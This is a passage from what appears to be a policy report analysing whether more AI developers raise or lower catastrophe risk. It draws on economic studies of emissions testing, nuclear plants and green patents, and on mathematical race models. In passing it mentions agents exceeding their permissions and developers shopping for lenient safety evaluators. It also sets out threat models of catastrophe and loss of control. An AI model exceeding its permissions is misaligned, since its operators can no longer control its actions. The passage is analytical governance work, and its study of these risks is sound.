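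Polemis and Stengos (2019), in *Does competition prevent industrial pollution?*, used data from 1987 to 2012 and allowed the relationship between market concentration and pollution to differ above and below a threshold. They found an inverted V, with pollution highest at a middling level of concentration. If that is right, concentration would appear to increase pollution in a sound study of mostly fragmented industries and to reduce it in an equally sound study of mostly concentrated ones. The most capable AI models come from a handful of developers, but there is no reason to expect AI risk to peak at the same level of concentration as factory pollution.

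### Which activity matters for AI

Buchanan's argument applies to AI only where the danger grows with sales. The danger from agents working for customers does grow this way, because each additional hour of work gives an agent another chance to exceed its permissions. If a monopolist charged more and sold half as many agent-hours, this part of the risk would fall by roughly half.

Each tonne of a chemical harms the neighbours about equally, but nearly all the danger from misuse of AI comes from a few customers. A higher price drives away the customers who value the product least, so these few may be among the last to leave. Suppose 10 million people subscribe to a model at $20 a month, and 20 of them hope to use it to make a weapon. If a monopolist raises the price to $60 and half the subscribers leave, the 20 will stay if they are prepared to spend $50,000 on an attack. The monopolist then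 sells half as many subscriptions, but the danger from misuse stays the same.

A model in training or internal use can be dangerous before anyone buys it. For this part of the risk, the relevant measure of activity is how many highly capable models developers train and how capable those models are. If four developers each train one such model a year, and each model has a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is about 8 in 10,000. A single developer that trained one model with the same care would reduce the total to 2 in 10,000, which favours concentration. But that developer might use its extra profits to train two far more capable models, each with a 5 in 10,000 chance, which would bring the total to about 10 in 10,000. Korinek and Vipra were concerned about this danger when they warned that a dominant firm might reach powerful models sooner.

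A finding that concentrated industries pollute less because they produce less is barely relevant to AI without evidence that concentration would also lead to fewer or less capable models. A finding that firms in concentrated industries take more care is easier to apply, provided the reason for the extra care also exists in AI.

### When customers want the harmful option

Paint buyers are mostly indifferent to what happens to the factory's neighbours, but in some markets customers want the product that does more harm to outsiders. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied one such market, vehicle emissions testing in New York State.

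New York State requires regular emissions tests and licenses private garages to do them. It fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Drivers want their cars to pass because a failure means paying for repairs. The people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage a driver chooses.

A garage that fails a car risks losing much more than the fee. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee could expect to pay over $2,200 a year for service and repairs, and about half of that would be gross profit for the garage. If failing the car lowers the chance of getting that business by one percentage point, it costs the garage about $11 in expected profit, as much as the whole fee outside the city. In Bennett and colleagues' data, owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

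Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so with each additional rival, about 1 in 80 of the cars that would have failed passed instead.

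Garages close to one another might simply learn tricks from their neighbours. Four comparisons suggest that they were afraid of losing customers:

- The 442 stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Each rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for cars from model year 2000 or earlier, and had almost no effect for newer ones. Mechanics could hide faults more easily in the older cars, because the test allowed more of a car's self-checks to be incomplete.
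- Rivals had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.
- Each rival raised the pass rate by about 0.29 points at garages in their first year of testing, against 0.07 points at established ones.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge they can't be certain competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. The effect on air pollution may have been disproportionately large, because the dirtiest 1 percent of cars produce about a fifth of all vehicle emissions. New York was enforcing its rules at the time. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, including at least one at every station, and revoked 66 licences.

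The same mechanism probably saved lives in English hospitals after 2006. The government fixed the price, so rivals competed on what customers cared about, which was survival for patients and passing the test for drivers. In the earlier algebra, *R*′(*s*), the extra revenue from a dollar of safety, was positive for the hospitals and negative for the garages, and more competition strengthened the incentive in each case.

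More rivals don't always lead to more misconduct, even when misconduct is profitable. *Competition and Misconduct*, a theoretical paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, concludes that a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specializing, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. An AI developer could specialize in serving cautious customers, such as banks. AI engineers might also feel more strongly about helping to make a pathogen than mechanics do about an old car's exhaust.

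### Which AI customers resemble the drivers

New York's drivers gain from leniency, bear little of the harm, can tell whether they got a lenient result, and can easily try another garage. AI customers who resemble them in all these ways will push developers toward danger, and competition will strengthen that pressure.

Would-be attackers fit the description, but they bring in little revenue and no respectable developer wants them. The customers who matter commercially are legitimate users who run into safeguards, such as the virus researchers in the earlier filter example. They don't want a catastrophe any more than drivers want smog. But they notice immediately when a model refuses a request, and they can try another model in less time than it takes to drive two blocks.

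A business that wants an agent to work all night without asking for permission is less like the drivers, because the agent might damage the business's own systems. If the business has built its software around one developer's models, it also has reasons not to switch, as the owner of a luxury car does. Consumers with monthly subscriptions can leave more easily.

To find out how much this matters, a researcher would want to know the AI equivalent of the 11 percent, which is the share of customers who cancel, or take their request to a rival, after a model refuses. Developers are well placed to measure this. It would also help to study new developers, since new garages responded most strongly to rivals. The pressure may be weaker in AI, though, because a new developer can cut its price to attract customers and a new garage in New York could not.

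The closest match may be a developer that hires someone to evaluate its model. The developer wants a favourable result so that it can release the model, and other people would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. It learns the result and can hire a different evaluator next time, a practice accountants call *audit shopping*. The New York evidence suggests that evaluators who compete for developers' fees will become more lenient, even if the law punishes those who are caught.

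A government could avoid this problem by choosing the evaluator and paying it from a levy on developers. The same reasoning supports Trout's preference for a single mutual insurer, since insurers competing for a developer's premium might compete by inspecting less. But a study of garages is much weaker evidence about how many developers there should be than about how many inspectors there should be.

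### Nuclear plants under new owners

A careless nuclear plant produces the same electricity as a careful one, so customers have no way to reward safety. From the late 1990s, many US states opened electricity generation to competition, and about half of the country's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

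*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved at nuclear reactors that moved to new owners. Hausman compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that did not move to new owners. An earlier version in her dissertation, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), covers 103 reactors.

| | Average per reactor per year | Change after transfer | Change for a given output |
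|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | 0.86 | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | 0.07 | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | 0.44 | −35% | −42% |

None of the changes in the middle column is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, although Hausman can rule out an increase of more than about 6 percent in shutdowns or enforcement actions. In the last column, the results for shutdowns and enforcement actions are significant. The two columns differ because the reactors ran more of the time under their new owners, which gave more opportunities for something to go wrong, but the owners took enough extra care to outweigh this.

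Lost revenue is a likely reason. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run. Hausman cites a 2011 government report that put variable costs at about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 4.1 cents for fossil-fuel steam plants. If the fossil-fuel plants set the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns roughly $450,000 a day above its running costs and loses that money every day it is shut. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers, while the new owners had to pay it themselves. One new owner flew a specialist and his equipment between reactors on the company jet to fix a generator.

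Many of the faults that endanger a reactor also interrupt its output, which reduces the owner's revenue. Other faults can still threaten revenue if an inspector might find them, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at plants and can order an unsafe plant to close. A change in liability can't explain Hausman's result, because the Price-Anderson Act treats both kinds of owner alike.

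Owners may still neglect precautions that aren't needed to keep the plant running and that the regulator is unlikely to notice. Hausman gives spent fuel storage and site security as possible examples. She also warns that the owner of a plant about to close may skip repairs because there are few future profits to protect. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) noted that some American plants might struggle to stay profitable in the long run.

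The study also does not estimate the effect of having more firms in a market, because ownership, prices and incentives all changed together. Hausman generally found no effect from the number of reactors a plant's parent company owned, so the study gives little support for having fewer AI developers. The transferred reactors had been running at 70 percent of capacity beforehand, against 82 percent for the others, and enforcement actions against them had been rising. Some of them may have been performing unusually badly and would have improved under any owner. But the gains grew over time, which is some evidence against a temporary recovery.

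The most serious limitation is that nobody can observe the chance of a meltdown. If the transfers had doubled it from 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year to 1 in 10,000, 50 transferred reactors would have had an average of 0.05 meltdowns over ten years instead of 0.025. Researchers would almost certainly have seen no meltdowns either way, and they would still have seen fewer fires and shutdowns. Hausman argues that her measures reflect how well owners maintain their plants and cover much of the known risk from inside a reactor. That makes a hidden doubling unlikely, but her argument relies on engineers' understanding of how reactors fail. Nobody yet understands AI models well enough to say which small failures would predict a large one.

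AI developers lack both of the conditions that probably made nuclear owners careful. A developer loses money when its model crashes, but it keeps earning money from a model that helps an attacker unnoticed, and no inspector is in place to shut that model off. A law could authorize inspectors to suspend a developer's sales when they find a serious flaw, which would give the developer a reason to fix it before anyone was hurt. At an annualized revenue of $50 billion, a one-week suspension of all sales would cost OpenAI nearly $1 billion, about a thousand times the maximum fine for violating California's law on frontier AI. A developer would have much less reason to fix a model that it was about to retire.

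### Buyers who care about outsiders

Some customers do want to protect outsiders, and competition may then help those outsiders. According to a 2021 OECD committee report cited in *Minimizing Costs, Maximizing Sustainability* (Grinstein and Larkin, 2026), competition supports environmental goals where consumers prefer environmentally friendly products.

Philippe Aghion, Roland Bénabou, Ralf Martin and Alexandra Roulet tested this idea on the car industry in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (2023). They combined data on 8,562 firms that filed patents in 42 countries between 1998 and 2012 with surveys of environmental attitudes and measures of competition. Firms whose markets contained more people concerned about the environment were more likely to develop clean technology, such as electric engines, and this effect was larger where competition was stronger.

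Their explanation is that a greener product lets a firm escape competition. Suppose a carmaker would earn $30 million if it alone sold a cleaner car. If competition with a rival is so fierce that neither profits from ordinary cars, the cleaner car adds the full $30 million. If the two avoid undercutting each other and already earn $10 million each, it adds only $20 million. The extra incentive from competition disappears if buyers won't pay more for a cleaner car.

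This comparison is the most hopeful for people who want more AI developers, but also the least direct. The study counts patents rather than pollution. Buyers can tell an electric car from a petrol one, and some of the demand for clean technology may be self-interested, because an electric car also saves its owner money on fuel.

When buyers can't check a firm's claims themselves, the firm can charge extra without doing what it claims. Volkswagen sold diesel cars as clean, then admitted in 2015 that it had installed software to make them perform better in emissions tests than on the road. Customers willing to pay for cleaner air got dirty cars. A government department that wanted to buy AI only from careful developers would face a harder problem, because there is no agreed way to measure how much a developer's precautions lower the chance of a catastrophe. The department would have to rely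 on evaluators, so it would need to know who chose and paid them.

Competition authorities face a related problem when firms claim that a merger or agreement would benefit the environment. The economist Roman Inderst and the legal scholar Stefan Thomas have examined how far an authority concerned with consumers' welfare can count harm to other people. Such an authority would count the harm to the extent that consumers would pay to prevent it.

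The four cases differ in how much customers will pay to protect outsiders. Some car buyers will pay for this, so competition for their business can help. People who buy chemicals or electricity will pay roughly nothing for it, so any improvement has to come from another incentive, such as avoiding the cost of a shutdown. New York's drivers reward businesses that fail to protect outsiders, so competition does damage. AI developers have customers of all three kinds, and we can't tell from a single study which kind will matter most.

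The scale also shows that an ordinary competition review would count victims' losses only to the extent that customers were willing to pay to prevent them. If a merger of two AI developers raised the chance of a catastrophe but lowered subscription prices, customers who ignored the danger when they bought would appear better off.

### What these industries share with AI

The table compares the four industries with AI, using the features that did most to explain the results.

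| | Factories | Emissions tests | Nuclear plants | Carmakers | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who bears most of the harm studied** | Outsiders | Outsiders | Mainly outsiders, in a large accident | Outsiders | Outsiders, in a catastrophe |
| **What customers want** | Mostly indifferent | The harmful option | Cannot choose by safety | Some pay for less harm | Differs between customers |
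| **Does harm grow with sales?** | Usually | Yes | Partly | Yes | For some risks only |
| **Can an inspector stop the activity?** | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes, for unlawful cars | Not routinely |
| **What researchers counted** | Toxic releases | Cars that passed | Small incidents and violations | Clean patents | No catastrophe to count |
| **Could one failure cause a loss too large to recover from?** | No | No | No | No | Yes, in the extreme case |

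The nuclear entry in the last row is debatable for a town that has to be abandoned, but it holds for a country. After Fukushima, Japan could still compensate the victims and rewrite its safety rules.

An industry that survives a disaster can become safer afterwards, which also affects what researchers later measure. After a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the NRC revised its fire regulations. After Three Mile Island, the electricity companies founded an institute to inspect one another. All the reactors in Hausman's study operated under the rules and habits that came out of those failures, so she measured the effect of competition in an industry that had already responded to serious accidents. If the AI industry's first major failure killed everyone, it would have no chance to make such changes.

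## Account for racing and for losses that fall on every firm

AI developers may face both a very large reward for being first and the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every firm, whoever caused it. None of the industries in the earlier sections combines the two. The first company to patent a drug can take most of the profit, but its rivals stay in business if the drug kills patients. A nuclear accident can hurt every operator in a country, but no operator gains much by starting its reactor a month before the others.

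Together, racing and losses that fall on every firm weaken the argument from charter value. A bank that lends carefully protects its future profits, because it will usually survive a reckless rival's failure. A careful AI developer could still lose everything through another developer's mistake, and its care may also make it lose the race.

Economists have little data on such a race, so they have built mathematical models of one. The models give different results on whether adding competitors makes a race more dangerous, because they differ in a few assumptions that we can compare with the AI industry.

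### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016) models the basic problem as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

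If nobody knows any team's capability, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. A slight cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the added danger matters only if that team wins, which is less likely with more rivals. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster drops to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five.

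Even in this model, adding teams can reduce the danger. Suppose each team knows its own capability but not the others', and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 2.1 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

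### A race with numbers

The following model is this report's own and is simpler than the published ones. Each of *n* firms has the same budget and puts a fraction *x* of it into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its own *x* divided by the sum of everyone's. If it wins, it causes a catastrophe with probability *x*. A firm that wins without causing a catastrophe gets a prize worth *V*. A catastrophe costs every firm *K*, which could be the value of its existing business, and nobody gets the prize.

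Suppose all the firms have chosen the same *x*, and one of them considers raising its own by a small amount Δ.

- Its chance of winning rises by (*n* − 1)Δ/(*n*²*x*), and a win is worth (1 − *x*)*V* on average.
- It already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and that win is now less safe, which costs it Δ*V*/*n*.
- The overall chance of a catastrophe rises by Δ/*n*, which costs it Δ*K*/*n*.

In equilibrium, where no firm can do better by changing its own choice, the gain equals the two costs. This gives

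*x* = (*n* − 1)*V* / [(2*n* − 1)*V* + *nK*],

which is also the chance of a catastrophe.

| Firms | *K* = 0 | *K* = *V* | *K* = 10*V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 44% | 29% | 7% |

As in the earlier algebra for a single firm, harm to outsiders appears nowhere in the formula.

The firms' own losses do make them more careful, as the charter-value argument predicts, but one firm acting alone can reduce the risk only slightly. With five firms and *K* = *V*, the winner has a 28.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If one firm put its whole budget into safety, it would never win, and the risk would stay the same because one of the other four would win instead. If the others didn't respond, a single firm could lower the risk to 27.0 percent at most, and it would have to give up nearly half of its own chance of winning to do so.

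### More firms, and more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety makes AGI less likely to end in "doom" but slows its arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and the risk of doom rises.

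Firms in the model expect to gain from AGI if there are few enough of them. Above a critical number, they expect to lose from it but race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had left the race, so the firm may as well stay in and hope to win.

The illustration has a similar cutoff at three firms when *K* = *V*. With two firms, each expects to gain 0.2*V*. With three, each expects to break even, and with five, each expects to lose 0.14*V*. But if one of the five quit, the other four would still race, with a 27 percent chance of catastrophe. The firm that quit would expect to lose 0.27*V*, nearly twice as much as if it had stayed.

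In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more money always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the cutoff, but it makes AGI more dangerous when the number is above it. A likely reason is that firms with something to gain from AGI will spend part of the extra money on protecting that gain. So even if a shortage of money explains Rose's airline result, that result would be a poor guide to a crowded AI race, where richer developers could be more dangerous.

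*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates racing from losses that fall on every firm, the two features that distinguish AI from the source industries. It models the period after AI can automate AI engineering but before it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, developers split their computing power between serving customers and doing research. Faster research improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to control each new system.

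| Scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 percent is an assumption, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. So the table doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. It does show that removing the prize for speed eliminates most of the danger, even if each developer still ignores the losses it imposes on its rivals. That result depends partly on the order of the steps. If developers first count those losses in full but still compete for the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent.

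The table also assumes that adding developers raises the industry's total danger only if developers go faster. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, developers may slow down as their number grows beyond three. Total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because there are more developers who could cause an accident.

The common rule in the last row sets the pace that maximizes the developers' joint payoff. Gan's calculation leaves out losses to everyone else, and a rule that counted them might set a slower pace.

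### When the least careful firm sets the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of firms, although Polborn also co-developed the AGI race model. In the 2025 paper, each firm decides how far to loosen the limits on its technology. Looser limits make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the firm with the loosest limits.

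A firm that is stricter than its rivals gains no protection, because the loosest firm sets the risk for all of them. Being stricter only lowers its chance of winning, so it relaxes its limits until they match its rivals'. All firms end up equally reckless, at a level determined by the firm that most wants to win. A single developer would be safer than two, but adding competitors beyond two makes the firms more careful, provided that no firm values winning more than it fears the catastrophe.

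We can reproduce the reversal by changing one assumption in the illustration. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the highest *x* that any firm chooses, rather than the winner's *x*. The safest equilibrium is then

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V* / [(2*n* − 1)*V* + *n*²*K*].

| Firms | *K* = 0, either assumption | *K* = *V*, winner sets the risk | *K* = *V*, least careful firm sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 14% |
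| 5 | 44% | 29% | 12% |

One firm's incentives explain this result. If the firm raises its *x* by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by 0.25 percentage points with one rival but only 0.16 points with four, so it gains less from recklessness when it has more rivals. When the winner sets the risk, the danger the firm adds falls even faster as the number of rivals grows, because the firm is less likely to win. When the least careful firm sets the risk, a firm that becomes less careful than the others adds the full danger however many rivals it has, so with four rivals it has less to gain than with one but just as much to lose.

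With *K* = 0, adding firms raises the risk under either assumption. An AI company could be close to *K* = 0 if its owners care only about money and the prize is far larger than their existing business. Owners who count their own lives in *K* are closer to Polborn's case.

The benefit of extra competitors may be smaller than Polborn calculates. In one example, the catastrophe is ten times as bad for a firm as winning is good, and a small lead is nearly decisive. The paper's formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two firms and 32 percent with five. But the formula only rules out gains from tiny changes in a firm's limits. At 32 percent, one of five firms could loosen its limits by 5 percent and raise its chance of winning from 20 to 52 percent, which more than makes up for the added danger. With five firms, the lowest risk at which no firm would gain from any change, small or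 large, is about 38 percent. Adding three firms still lowers the risk, but by 4 percentage points instead of 10.

Polborn also assumes that the same limits are safe or dangerous for everyone. If developers can make independent mistakes, each additional developer adds another chance of disaster. Two developers that each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe create a total risk of about 10 percent, while five safer developers, at 4 percent each, create a total risk of about 18 percent.

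Different AI dangers fit different assumptions. An attacker looking for help with a pathogen will probably use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so that risk depends on the least careful developer. If only the first system to surpass human scientists is dangerous, the risk depends mostly on how careful the winner is. Accidents with experimental models can happen at any developer, so that risk depends directly on the number of developers. Nobody knows which of these dangers contributes most to the total risk, so the theoretical models can't show how many developers there should be.

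### When shared ruin drops out of the decision

Firms in the illustration take less risk when *K* is larger. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025, revised 2026), which concerns two states racing to deploy AGI, a larger shared catastrophe restrains neither state. The same reasoning applies to firms.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion and has a 90 percent chance of going well, in which case the first to deploy wins a prize of $500 billion and the other gets nothing. Otherwise, both lose $10 trillion. Deploying first is worth

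0.9 × $500 billion − 0.1 × $10 trillion − $100 billion = −$650 billion.

A player that waits while its rival deploys the same technology still expects to lose 0.1 × $10 trillion, or $1 trillion, from catastrophe. Deploying first carries the same expected loss but is better than waiting by $350 billion, so the player deploys, even though it would be better off if neither did. The $350 billion advantage would be the same if the catastrophe cost $20 trillion.

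Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, competing players deploy for any prize above about $111 billion. A player that counted the catastrophe as a loss it could avoid would deploy only for a prize above about $1.2 trillion, and a planner who counted both players' losses would require $2.3 trillion.

The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to deploy if the player waits. In the example, waiting becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival would wait too exceeds 35 percent, because waiting then reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by more than the $350 billion advantage of going first. If the catastrophe cost $20 trillion, the threshold would fall to 17.5 percent. So a worse catastrophe does encourage restraint when restraint might prevent it.

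*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their pace over time and respond to each other. The danger grows as their capabilities move ahead of a safety threshold that advances at a fixed rate. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, they slow down to match the progress of safety. At risk levels in between, either can happen. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, slowing down is harder to sustain.

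Caution can make things worse in Tan's model if each developer thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a developer believes it has a 9 percent chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe and its rival has a 10 percent chance. It then has a further reason to deploy first, because it thinks doing so would protect everyone and reduce the expected loss by $100 billion. If each developer believes it is the safer one, both speed up, so developers that take catastrophe seriously could race harder than those that don't.

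Competition may also delay deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release systems too early, but that without one, firms may wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. The size of the first-mover advantage is therefore the first assumption to check.

That prize could be smaller than race models suppose. A RAND report examines whether an early lead in AGI would last or whether rivals could invest and imitate until it disappeared. So far no AI developer has taken the whole market, and OpenAI and Anthropic grew at similar rates in the third quarter of 2026. In Gan's model, making an early arrival half as decisive lowers the risk with three developers from 75 to 49 percent. But developers might be racing to build a future system that dominates in a way today's products don't, and current revenue is weak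 evidence about that possibility.

### Promises that depend on rivals

These models are arguments from assumptions that were often chosen with AI in mind, so agreement between several of them isn't evidence that AI developers behave this way. Checking whether developers tie their precautions to what their rivals do would partly test the models, because the mechanisms from the source industries give developers little reason to do this except where rivals compete for the same customers.

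Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

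Both policies closely match Tan's reasoning that if a rival will create the danger anyway, holding back gives up the prize and prevents little. But a company looking for an excuse to hurry would write much the same policy, so readers can't infer the motive from the wording.

A promise that lapses when rivals are careless can also encourage them to be careful, just as the threat of a price war can hold a cartel together. This works only if rivals fear the response more than they want the lead and can see whether the promise still holds.

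Whether a firm gains by promising restraint unconditionally depends on how many rivals it has. In the illustration with *K* = *V* and the winner setting the risk, if one of two firms publicly binds itself to *x* = 10 percent, its rival does best by cutting its own *x* from 20 to 15.5 percent. The risk falls to 13 percent, and the expected gain of the firm that made the promise rises from 0.20*V* to 0.22*V*. If one of five firms makes the same promise, the other four barely respond. The risk falls from 28.6 to about 26 percent, and the firm's expected loss grows from 0.14*V* to 0.18*V*.

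This partly supports UChicago Harris's account of the AGI race model, in which a firm that credibly commits to moving cautiously can lead its competitors to slow down. But in Gan's model, a small amount of restraint by one of three developers has no effect on the others' pace, and a larger amount slows them only partly.

OpenAI's pauses after the attack on Hugging Face fit the race models less well, because the company didn't wait for its rivals to stop. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to pause, and it might have lost little ground by doing so. But a developer in the strictest version of Tan's race would have kept going.

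One historical case resembles the model's two features. In 1942, American physicists believed Germany was trying to build an atomic bomb, and some feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn doubts that anyone could know the chance so precisely. The first hydrogen bomb test to use dry fuel later released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated.

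The German armaments minister Albert Speer wrote that the same fear contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. If Speer was right, Germany held back partly for fear of a catastrophe that would also have destroyed its enemy. One case can't establish how AI developers would behave, especially when much of the testimony comes from memoirs, but it counts against the idea that the risk of shared ruin never affects a race.

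### Agreements to slow down

If every firm would prefer a slower race, they have a reason to slow down together. Suppose the five firms in the illustration, again with *K* = *V*, all agree to *x* = 10 percent. Each now expects to gain 0.08*V* instead of losing 0.14*V*. But a firm that secretly raised its *x* to about 22 percent would expect to gain 0.13*V*, so the agreement needs a way to detect cheating.

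In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace for the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own but left the pace to be settled with others. Sam Altman agreed with the essay's call and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

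The race models would predict that division. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but it could lose its lead if it slows down alone. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that companies may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to keep up. So a developer that calls for regulation while still racing isn't necessarily being hypocritical.

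Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to several layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Each developer therefore gains as much as before from going faster. More safety work could still help. In Gan's model, requiring every developer to spend 25 percent rather than 5 percent of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, even though the developers respond by racing harder.

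Evaluators could also make a slowdown easier to agree on later. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that the risk of ruin rises when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. An evaluator inside each company could shorten that delay, if the companies let it report on their pace as well as their safety. But reporting on pace could also increase risk, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know how close their rivals are may take more risks than teams that don't.

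Another argument for concentration is that fewer developers are generally easier to monitor. This argument is about enforcing an agreement, so evidence from airlines or hospitals neither supports nor weakens it. Competition law can hinder such an agreement, since regulators normally treat a deal among rivals to hold back their products as a harm to customers.

Tan proposes changing what firms stand to win or lose. One option is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. This avoids having to collect damages after everyone is dead, but fully correcting the incentive would require a deposit of twice a player's own loss from catastrophe, or $20 trillion in the example above. Another option is to give the runner-up a share of the prize. That share would have to be about 48 percent for competing players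 to wait as long as the planner would, so a token share would achieve little.

### A sole developer

The illustration gives zero risk when *n* = 1 because it leaves out honest mistakes and any profit from launching sooner, so it doesn't show that merging all the developers would eliminate the risk. The $1.25 trillion developer in the earlier example skipped tests to launch sooner, at a 1 percent risk of ruin, without pressure from any rival. If the catastrophe also did $10 trillion of harm to outsiders, their expected loss would be $100 billion, four times what the firm stood to gain.

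Fudenberg and Koh find that competing firms never stop developing earlier than a monopolist would, at least when they can observe each other perfectly. This result favours a single developer over two. But the monopolist chooses when to stop based on its own payoff, so it may stop well after outsiders would want it to.

A merger within one country also leaves foreign rivals in the race. Suppose four American developers compete with one foreign developer, and the American ones merge into a firm with the same budget as its rival. With *K* = *V*, the risk in the illustration falls from 29 to 20 percent if it depends on the winner, but rises from 12 to 14 percent if it depends on the least careful firm. If the merged firm had a much larger budget, it could pull ahead far enough to slow down, or its rival could take fewer precautions to keep up.

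Governments might then take over the race from firms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a contest between the United States and China would probably leave less time to learn how to control advanced AI and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. A government that believes it would lose its independence if it lost the race has much more reason to accept a large risk than a company, which can lose its market to a rival and carry on in another business.

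The claim that a country must race because its rival will is open to dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, partly because it makes the rival more likely to race. A RAND model treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by speeding up, whatever the other does. Tan reports that mutual restraint becomes stable in that model once the expected harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being first. But even then, restraint is only one possible outcome, and each side has to trust the other to choose it.
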